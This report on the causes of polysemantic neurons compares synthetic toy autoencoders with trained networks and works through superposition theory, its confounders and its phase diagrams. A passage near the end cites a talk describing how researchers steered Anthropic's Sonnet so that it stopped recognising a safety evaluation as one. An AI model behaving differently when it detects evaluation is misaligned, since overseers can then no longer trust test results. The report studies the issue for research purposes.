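# Toy models and real networks in the search for the causes of polysemanticity

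## What polysemanticity is and what could cause it

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, the same neuron in an image classifier may respond to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, because they undermine the obvious first step of listing what each neuron detects. Researchers have known about polysemantic neurons for years and still disagree about what causes them. Some look for the cause in networks trained on real images and text. Others build toy models, which are very small networks trained on synthetic data, so that they can change one factor at a time.

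### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error.

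For example, a layer with two neurons might receive the inputs 0.5, 1 and 0. Neuron A has weights 2, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.5, so its sum is 1 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Neuron B has weights −1, −1 and 3 and no bias, so its sum is −0.5 − 1 + 0 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The layer's output is (0.5, 0), a point in a plane with one axis for each neuron. Similarly, the output of a layer with 512 neurons is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

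A direction in a layer's activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance equal parts of two neurons. Each neuron also has a direction, which runs along its own axis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a mention of a particular famous person. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and adding up the products.

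The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is anything a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. This problem doesn't arise in a toy model, because the experimenter builds the inputs out of features and so knows them beforehand.

Many of the toy models are autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer. If the middle layer has fewer dimensions than the input, the network has to compress the input. A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input and is trained to keep most of that layer at zero for any one input. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to extract features from the activations of another, already trained network.

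### One neuron, several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron sits in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, under the label 4e:55. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported that it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. They considered whether cars and cats might share some visual trait and rejected the idea. Their evidence was feature visualization, a method that alters an image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, with no common pattern behind them that they could find. (One of those researchers, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now counts the classic examples from image models as errors.)

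A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. The curve detectors in an earlier layer of the same network are nearly monosemantic. Each responds to curved lines of a certain radius and orientation, and Olah and colleagues could write a curve detector by hand that behaved much like the trained one.

A neuron can respond to pictures that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. The two orientations are distinct patterns of pixels, and earlier neurons detect them separately, but both are dog heads. Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore requires judging that the things it responds to are unrelated. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that this judgement can change with what the observer counts as a single concept.

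Polysemanticity makes a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately.

It is hard to say how common polysemantic neurons are. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post on the terms of the debate, cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to describe some 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them. The other descriptions may have failed because the neurons have many meanings, because they have none that anyone would recognise, or because the method is poor.

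### Superposition is a different thing

People often confuse polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, with superposition, which is one explanation of it. A layer has superposition if it linearly represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

Three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the second feature's direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference. Applying a ReLU to the reading would correct it to 0. But if the first and second features are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and a ReLU doesn't correct that. The arrangement can still be worthwhile if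 features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two features are then rarely present together.

With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature. Superposition in a layer of neurons therefore implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, even with only two features.

Store them in a layer of two neurons, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons: the first feature along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). Give both neurons a bias of 1. With each feature either absent or present at strength 1, the activations are these:

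| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| first only | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| second only | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| both | 2.41 | 1.00 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron A responds the same way to either feature, and neuron B gives the same value when both are present as when neither is. Subtracting the biases and reading along the two directions still recovers both features exactly, without interference. The layer has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give two monosemantic units.

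Whether a rotation can recover all the features a network represents depends on how many it represents, not on how many the world contains. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a world with 10 million features and a layer 10,000 wide. If the network represents ten of those features, someone may be able to find a rotation that recovers all ten, but if it represents a million, no such rotation exists.

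### When it makes sense to ask about a neuron

Nothing in the table favors aligning the features with the neurons' axes. The biases keep both sums above zero, so the ReLU never changes anything, and the tilted arrangement works as well as a straight one. In some parts of a network, nothing ever favors the axes. A language model begins by turning each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix and build the inverse of that matrix into the weights that follow, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but every coordinate now means something else. Whether coordinate 17 is polysemantic therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

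An activation function that works on each neuron separately changes this. Applying a ReLU to the pair (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Turning the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning it back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on whether the pair is turned before the ReLU, the axes are no longer interchangeable with other directions. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the directions of a privileged basis.

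Training can favour the neuron axes even when the architecture does not. For example, a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations favours features that line up with neurons. A feature of strength 1 along one axis adds 1 to the sum, while the same feature at 45 degrees between two axes adds 0.707 + 0.707, or about 1.41. Noise during training can also break the symmetry if its distribution changes under rotation. Switching off single neurons at random therefore has this effect, but adding equal, independent Gaussian noise to every neuron does not.

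A privileged basis only makes the question meaningful. It does not guarantee that features line up with neurons, and often they don't.

The same distinction applies within a transformer, the architecture of current language models. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output, and no activation function acts on its coordinates one at a time. The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which read from the stream and write back to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, finding superposition somewhere in a language model does not explain its polysemantic neurons.

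### Three routes without superposition

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons could look polysemantic in a network that has no superposition. In the simplest, shown in the table, the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Activation functions normally favor this alignment to some extent, so the post gives three reasons why it might not occur.

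One possible cause is that training stops at solutions that are good but not optimal, and these can mix unrelated features. Sparse features make this worse because mixing two features that seldom occur together seldom causes an error, so the pressure to separate them is weak and can be smaller than the random fluctuations of training. The post describes this as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Another possible cause is correlation. If two features usually occur together, or usually exclude each other, one neuron may represent a weighted combination of both. This could explain some odd pairings, since datasets are full of correlations that people overlook (traces of a particular camera, for example), but it is unlikely to explain the most blatant cases in language models.

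The remaining reason is that the computation itself may call for a mixture. A small ReLU network can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* through the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4,

by approximating each square with straight segments. Its neurons then respond to *x* + *y* or to *x* − *y*. A researcher who varies *x* and *y* one at a time will find neurons that react to both and may call them polysemantic, although a network with four neurons has room to spare for two quantities. One could also say that the sum and the difference are the real features here and that the researcher started with the wrong list.

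On the second route, features are not directions. In a linear representation, multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant should change how strong its features are, but not which features are present. When researchers at the company Conjecture did this to a layer of InceptionV1, the predicted label sometimes changed, in one case from a cougar to a fire screen. The post takes such effects seriously but argues that networks probably use linear representations for most of the information they rely on, because linear methods work well for reading and steering them.

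The third route to polysemanticity doesn't involve features. A network could memorise its data in something like a dense binary code, where each neuron contributes a digit that means nothing alone. Mathematicians have constructed such networks on paper to prove what a network of a given size can represent. Training is unlikely to produce these constructions, because they often need weights too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Something similar might still arise in a network that has to memorise a lot of patternless data.

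None of this is evidence that the alternatives occur in practice. The post acknowledges that it has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see.

### The candidate causes

The cases in the rest of the report are relevant to six possible causes of polysemanticity, and more than one may operate in the same network.

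- Too few dimensions. The network has more useful features than neurons and stores them in superposition.
- Chance at initialization. Weights start at random values, so a neuron may begin with a slight lead on two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both. This can happen even with enough neurons for every feature, and the name for it is incidental polysemanticity.
- The loss function and the minimum that training finds. Several arrangements may fit the data about equally well, some with clean neurons and some without, and the loss and the optimizer decide between them.
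- Correlations in the data. Features that look unrelated to a person may go together in the training set, or reliably exclude each other.
- A real common property that observers missed. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains the letters it started from.
- Faulty measuring tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that adds the word "John" to a language model's output both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel; the automated description of what makes the neuron fire did not mention John.

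The last two differ in kind from the others, since they would explain why a neuron looks polysemantic when it is not.

Each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If a layer has too few dimensions, one can widen it or train a sparse autoencoder to spread its contents over more directions. Neither helps if a neuron picked up two features by chance in a layer that had enough dimensions; in that case, one would start with the initialization or the training procedure. If the loss is responsible, a different loss might give clean neurons at the same size. If correlations are responsible, the remedy lies in the data. If a neuron only seems polysemantic because of how we describe or measure it, we need a better description or instrument rather than a change to the network. Mistaking one cause for another can waste a lot of work. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the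 example of disentangled representation learning, a large field whose methods almost always assume fewer underlying variables than the network has dimensions. These methods may separate features that are simply not aligned with the neurons, but their assumption is false under superposition.

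## Why causes are hard to separate in a trained network, and what a small model removes

An experiment to settle why neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars would require measurements that nobody can make in a trained network and comparisons that few people have the resources to run.

### Obstacles in a trained network

To test whether a layer has too few dimensions for its features, you would have to count the features and compare the count with the number of neurons, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers seldom have access to ground-truth features, meaning features known in advance. You would also need to know whether the features are sparse enough for superposition to benefit the network, and you can't measure how often a feature occurs before you know what it is. Elhage and colleagues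 list the sparsity of features in real models among their open questions. Their best guess was to train models of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularization (penalties that discourage large weights or activations), and to infer the sparsity of the features from the losses and from how sparsely the neurons fire.

A trained network is also a single observation of the combined effects of its layer widths, data, loss, regularization, optimizer and random starting weights. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) names three possible sources of polysemanticity in language models: too little capacity, unlucky starting weights, and splitting words into fragments, which may give one fragment several meanings. The paper then selects the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that respond most strongly to each class of text. For a set of film reviews with two classes, the two selections overlap by more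 than 60%. Any of the three sources could produce that overlap, and so could neurons that respond to something all film reviews have in common.

Comparing two existing models seldom isolates a cause, because a larger model has usually also had more training data. The data are a confounder, a factor that varies together with the suspected cause and could produce the same effect. A less obvious confounder is a word with several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money looks polysemantic, but it may only be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to inputs containing such words. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form and did not involve a genuinely different concept. The inputs were chosen for their ambiguous words, so the share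 in ordinary text may be much lower.

In principle, one could retrain a model with more neurons and change nothing else. A single retrained model wouldn't be enough, because results also vary with the random starting weights. For one of their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at every point. Testing ten widths with ten random starts each would take 100 training runs, which is easy for tiny networks but not feasible for a large language model. Even with enough compute, nobody could reduce how often a feature appears in natural text without changing much else about the text.

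The remaining obstacle is that results depend partly on the design of the tools. Someone who wants to know whether a layer has more features than dimensions might train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and count the features it finds. But the researcher chooses how many directions the autoencoder has, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a large enough one would end up with a direction for every data point. Training also rewards sparse activations, so the sparsity of the result partly reflects the training objective. And the method assumes that features are directions, so its output can't serve as independent evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated it. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether that hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

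Sparse autoencoders also have the problem with ambiguous words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that 18 to 32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish between senses of the same word. An autoencoder with four times as many directions gave almost the same proportions.

### What a synthetic autoencoder supplies

Elhage and colleagues avoided these obstacles by making up the data. The input to their basic model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its density, the probability that it is active, is *p* = 1 − *S*. A matrix *W* compresses the *n* numbers into *m* numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

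*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training minimizes the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*.

In a toy model, the experimenter sets the number of features and their density, and can read from the weights which features the network represents. If the weight vector *W*ᵢ has a length near 1, the network represents feature *i*, and if the length is near 0, it doesn't. To measure how much feature *i* shares its direction with other features, you project each of their directions onto it, square the results and add them up. For three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each feature. For features at right angles, it is 0.

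You can also add up the squared lengths of all the columns and divide by *m*, which gives the number of features per dimension, 3/2 = 1.5 in this example. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses this measure as a baseline and explains why it fails on real networks. The measure requires the true mapping from features to neurons, which nobody has, and it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights would raise the result from 1.5 to 6 without adding any features.

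Each factor has its own setting, so you can test the effect of density by changing only *p* and retraining. You can test the activation function the same way. Elhage and colleagues trained a second version of the model that differed only in having no ReLU at the output, and it never stored more features than it had dimensions. In this setup, then, superposition depends on the ReLU.

Small networks also take so little compute to train that a study can include many of them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) covers 84 networks, one for each combination of four ratios of features to dimensions, seven levels of sparsity and three random starts. In the first sweep, about 82% of the features counted as superposed in networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions at a sparsity of 0.99, even though every feature could have had its own dimension. This happened because training had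 stopped too early. At that sparsity a feature is active in only one input out of a hundred, so the network has little to learn it from. Toy models have confounders too, but this one was noticed because the correct answer was known. In a language model, where the correct answer isn't known, the same result would have been mistaken for a real finding.

You can even work out the smallest case on paper. Take two features and one dimension, with importance 1 for the first feature and *I* for the second, where *I* is at most 1, and leave out the biases. If the network keeps the first feature and drops the second, its error is the value of the second feature. The square of that value averages 1/3 when the feature is active, so the expected loss is *Ip*/3. The alternative is to store the features in opposite directions, *W* = (1, −1). The network then reproduces either feature perfectly if it occurs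 alone. If both occur, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. Both occur with probability *p*², so the expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Storing both features beats dropping one whenever

*p* < 2*I*/(1 + *I*).

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the density has to be below about 0.18.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case for all possible weights, also leaving out biases. He found another solution, in which both features point the same way, when the features are dense and both important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this could happen without correlated features. Researchers probably couldn't use algebra to find a similar oversight in a language model.

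### What the control costs

Every remedy rests on an assumption that real networks may not satisfy.

| Obstacle in a real network | What the toy model supplies | Assumption that pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which features there are, or how many | Each input coordinate is one feature, so there are *n* | Features are separate quantities that occur independently of each other |
| Nobody can measure how sparse the features are | The experimenter sets the density *p* | All features share one density |
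| One run fixes width, data, loss and starting weights together | Each has its own setting | The task is to reconstruct the input, with squared error as the loss |
| Retraining is expensive | Hundreds of runs cost little | A single small layer behaves like one layer among many in a large network |
| Feature-finding tools presuppose how features are stored | The weights show each feature's direction | Features are directions, because the design allows nothing else |

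Some of these assumptions are false for text. Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names appear less than once in a million tokens (words or word fragments), whereas a feature like "this text is in English" would be active most of the time in many data sets, so one shared density can't describe both. They also acknowledge that spreading the active values evenly between 0 and 1 was arbitrary. The task is artificial too. The autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, with the importance of each feature given, while a language model has to predict the next token, and a feature matters only as far as it helps with that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the toy model also lacks two parts of real networks, normalization (which rescales a layer's activations) and attention (which moves information between positions in a text).

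Several of these assumptions remove rival causes of polysemanticity along with unwanted complications. This is a more serious problem than the assumptions being false, because a false assumption does no harm if the result doesn't depend on it. If features are independent, correlations can't make a neuron polysemantic. If the features are known, an observer can't have overlooked a real common property. And if there are more features than dimensions, the network can't represent them all without superposition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the setup as a model organism "designed to encourage superposition", so finding superposition in it is weak evidence of how common superposition is elsewhere.

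The basic model also cannot show the polysemantic neurons it is supposed to explain, only superposition. Its middle layer has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis and, strictly speaking, no neurons. To show polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues had to build further models with a ReLU in the middle layer.

Researchers can vary the assumptions one at a time, like any other factor. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated many of the experiments, reported that the diagrams of when superposition occurs look quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used a different toy model. The details of its diagram also differed, but three qualitative properties agreed well with the original. The paper did not consider features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons. Agreement between differently built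 toy models makes a result more trustworthy, although they may all miss the same thing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* takes its inputs from the words of real texts, which drops the independence assumption while keeping the features known. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) stays closer to the original, using the same autoencoder and giving every feature the same importance.

### What an experiment can establish

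An experiment on the causes of polysemanticity can support three conclusions of very different strength.

- Possibility: the factor can produce polysemanticity. A single network may be enough, provided that the other candidate causes are absent from it.
- Dependence: polysemanticity varies with the factor in a stated way, for example by increasing as density falls. This takes a series of networks that differ only in that factor, with several random starts for each setting.
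- Attribution: the factor is what produces polysemanticity in a given real network, such as InceptionV1.

A toy model is well suited to showing whether a cause can produce polysemanticity and how polysemanticity depends on it, because the experimenter can remove some causes and adjust others. The dependence holds only under the model's assumptions and over the range tested. For example, the formula for two features in one dimension gives the exact conditions under which sharing the dimension beats dropping a feature, but it covers only two features and two ways of storing them.

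Attributing polysemanticity in a real network to a particular cause requires two things that no toy model provides. The first is the actual strength of that factor in the real network. To apply the formula to a pair of features in a language model, you would need their density and relative importance, and nobody has either number. The second is a reason to exclude the rival causes. A shortage of dimensions and an unlucky initialization can each produce a polysemantic neuron, so finding such a neuron doesn't tell you which one caused it. More toy experiments won't help with this and may make it worse, since each newly proven possibility is another cause to rule out.

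*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features and by whether a decoder can read them back. It leaves neurons out of the definition because a rotation alone can make them polysemantic. The paper also grades claims about individual features on a six-level scale. A claim near the bottom requires showing only that a property can be read from the activations, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

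To show that a shortage of dimensions causes polysemanticity in a real network, researchers would have to widen the network, or relieve the shortage in some other way, and check whether its neurons become less polysemantic by about the predicted amount. A toy model can supply that prediction, and it is most useful if the rival causes would produce a different result.

### Whether to start small

Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have identified the cause of polysemanticity in real networks. They wrote that neural networks show the phenomena they studied in at least some regimes, but that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Their intuition was that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would carry over. They were much less confident about how the networks developed during training and about the geometric patterns features formed, which struck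 them as almost "too elegant to be true". They based their optimism on a few qualitative matches with real networks and left open how anyone could tell whether the toy models are realistic.

They started small anyway because, in their words, "we do know what the features are". The fullest defense of that choice is an unsigned essay, *the pea the mouse and the llm*, which the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with the help of language models. Its argument is worth considering even if a language model helped write it. According to the essay, science seldom begins with the most complicated object available. Mendel studied heredity in peas because their traits were easy to isolate and count. When a reporter asked the cancer researcher Judah Folkman what his cure in mice meant, he answered that "if you are a mouse, and you have cancer, we can probably cure you". The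 essay grants that some phenomena appear only in large models, but argues that you have to understand something completely before you can ask which of its principles hold at a larger scale.

The comparison is slightly too generous to toy models. Peas and mice are real organisms, and a mouse shares ancestry and most of its physiology with humans, so we can expect some treatments to transfer. The toy autoencoder shares a training method and an activation function with many real networks, but the experimenter invented its data. It is also easy to forget Folkman's modesty. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, cites Anthropic's networks of 2 to 40 neurons as an example of toy models that have helped people understand larger systems. It describes superposition as neurons learning to respond to unrelated inputs, but that is polysemanticity, which superposition was proposed to explain.

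Neel Nanda puts the case for starting with real networks in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk. His example is work on Anthropic's model Sonnet, in which researchers seem to have used a direction in the activations to stop the model from treating a safety evaluation as an evaluation. He draws two lessons from it. Capable models allow researchers to study such behavior "in a way we just couldn't a year ago". And the method that worked was a simple difference between activations, whereas the field's long effort to reverse-engineer networks almost completely had been, in his view, useless. (He put it more strongly.)

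Nanda's lesson about capable models matters little for polysemanticity, which occurs in networks of any size. Even an autoencoder with 20 inputs can have neurons that mix their inputs, although it can't be used to study awareness of evaluations. Nanda's other lesson is harder to answer, because if a simple direction is enough to change what a model does, a correct account of why its neurons are polysemantic might make no practical difference. But that objection would apply equally to studying the causes in real networks.

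Sharkey and colleagues see merit in both approaches. They compare the networks that interpretability researchers study closely to the fruit flies and mice of biology, and they list what a good model organism needs. It should be open source, cheap, easy to use, and representative of many systems. It should also have repeatable training, open data, and several versions trained from different random starts. They say researchers have mostly used networks that meet only some of these criteria. The synthetic autoencoder easily meets nearly all of them, but whether it is representative is disputed. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field limited to small toy models, or to selected subtasks of larger ones, risks rewarding methods that fail in the real settings that matter for safety. They advise pursuing scientific understanding and engineering goals in parallel.

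Elhage and colleagues suggest a way to bring some of the toy model's control to full-sized networks. If someone could train a realistic network without superposition, even one that performed poorly, its features would be much easier to identify and could serve as ground truth for studying an ordinary network.

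## A small autoencoder with too few dimensions

The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), has to reconstruct *n* features from *m* dimensions. When *m* is smaller than *n*, the network has to drop some features or let their directions overlap. Which of these gives a lower loss depends mainly on how often the features are active.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

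The first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the twentieth was about a thousandth as important as the first. The control was the linear model, the same network without the ReLU.

At any density, a well-trained linear model keeps the five most important features at right angles to each other and drops the other fifteen. This is close to principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data by the directions along which they vary most. For each dropped feature, the model always outputs the feature's average value, which it stores in the bias, because that constant gives the smallest squared error.

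The result was the same with a ReLU at a density of 1, where every feature is always active. At lower densities, the ReLU network began to store extra features. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, while the most important ones each kept their own dimension. In the sparsest data, every feature overlapped with others. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

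An even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, makes the sequence easy to see. When the features were always active, the network stored two of them at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

All of these runs had the same shortage of dimensions, so a shortage alone doesn't produce superposition, even with a ReLU. The features also have to be sparse.

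### Benefit and interference

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss behaves like a sum of two parts:

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)²

The first sum, called feature benefit, runs over all features and falls as the network represents more of them. The second runs over all pairs of different features and measures interference. It squares every overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much to the sum as a positive one of the same size.

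If a linear model has one dimension for two features of importance 1, dropping one feature gives a loss of 1. Storing them in opposite directions at length 1 makes the first sum 0 but the second sum 2, because each feature interferes with the other. Shortening both directions to about 0.71 makes each sum 0.5, for a total loss of 1, which is the lowest possible. Sharing a dimension therefore never gives a linear model a lower loss than dropping a feature.

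To see what the ReLU changes, group the inputs by how many features are active. The loss becomes

*L* = *S*ⁿ*L*₀ + *pS*ⁿ⁻¹*L*₁ + … + *p*ⁿ*L*ₙ,

where *L*ₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly *k* active features. As *p* approaches zero, the first two terms dominate. With 20 features and a density of 0.01, about 82% of inputs are empty, 16.5% have one active feature, and only 1.7% have more than one. With the same 20 features and a density of 0.1, about 61% have more than one. What matters is therefore not just how rare each feature is but how many are active together, which also depends on how many features there are.

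Empty inputs only penalize positive biases, so nearly everything depends on *L*₁. For a single feature active at strength 1, it is

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(|*W*ᵢ|² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)².

The two sums are again benefit and interference, but the ReLU sets any negative interference to zero. The opposite pair that added 2 to the interference sum in the linear model therefore adds nothing here.

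A negative bias can also remove some positive interference. In the pentagon, neighboring features are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor. A bias of −0.31 would cancel this, but it would also reduce the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. The network would need longer weight vectors to compensate, and it would still miss any feature with a strength below 0.31. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and adjusted the lengths of their weight vectors to match.

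### Two features in one dimension

The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension left out biases, so a network that dropped a feature had to guess zero for it. With a bias, it can guess the feature's average value, *p*/2. If the two features are equally important, the expected loss from dropping one is then the variance of that feature:

*p*/3 − *p*²/4.

The cost of storing both as opposites, with *W* = (1, −1) and zero bias, is the same as before:

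*p*²/3.

The second expression is smaller when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Density *p* | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from storing them as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Dropping one of the two features produces more than nine times the loss of storing both at a density of 0.1, but a quarter of the loss at a density of 1.

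Without biases, the threshold would be 1. The value of 4/7 also holds only for these two settings of the weights. The opposite arrangement improves at high densities if you shorten both directions to a length of about 0.71 and add a bias of *p*/2 to each output. Without a ReLU, it would then have the same loss as dropping a feature. With one, its loss is slightly lower whenever *p* is below 1, because the ReLU raises negative outputs to zero and the true values are never negative. The gain is tiny in dense data, about 0.3% at a density of 0.8, and disappears at a density of 1, where both options have a loss of 1/12.

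When the two features are equally important, the transition is less clear-cut than one might expect from the number 4/7. In dense data, the network has several nearly equivalent options, some of which only half-represent each feature. In sparse data, storing both features in full is far better than dropping one.

### The phase diagram

If the second feature has importance *I*, at most 1, dropping it costs *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) and storing both as opposites costs (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Opposites are cheaper when

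*p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*).

For equal importance this gives 4/7 again. The threshold falls to 0.44 when the second feature is half as important as the first, and to 0.16 when it is a tenth as important. If the second feature is the more important one, the network would drop the first instead, and the same thresholds apply with the roles swapped. On a chart of density against relative importance, superposition therefore occupies a wedge centered on equal importance that widens as the features get rarer.

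Elhage and colleagues made such a chart by training networks. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. They colored the point by whether the second feature was missing, occupied the dimension alone, or shared it with the first. For comparison, they calculated the losses of the three obvious arrangements (keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both as opposites) and colored each point of a second chart by the arrangement with the lowest loss.

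Both charts have fairly sharp boundaries between the three outcomes, which is why *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the change a phase change. The calculated chart shows that the boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross. At the crossing, the two arrangements have equal losses but very different weights. The paper uses "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, while physicists usually reserve the term for very large systems.

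Similar boundaries appear with three features in two dimensions. The third feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave the third a dimension of its own.

Tom McGrath's exact solution, which leaves out biases, explains why the measured chart is blurred near the point where the three regions meet. In some places the best weights move smoothly from one arrangement to another. In other places the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be harder to reach from a random start. Because a trained network can end up with the worse arrangement, it is worth training several at each point.

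### Dimensions per feature

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and used 400 features with 30 dimensions. They then measured the number of dimensions per feature, which is *m* divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors. As the features get sparser, this number falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. It stays near 1/2 over a wide range of densities.

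At 1/2 the features form opposite pairs, with one pair in each dimension. Geometry plausibly explains the plateau. In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* directions can avoid positive overlaps, and 2*m* directions can do so only as opposite pairs at right angles to each other. With up to 2*m* features, all the interference can therefore be negative, which adds no error when only one feature is active. One more feature would introduce positive interference, so adding it lowers the loss only once the features are considerably sparser.

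The average hides a good deal of structure. To see how much room each feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with no overlaps has dimensionality 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each of three features at 120 degrees in a plane has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and each feature in a pentagon has 2/5.

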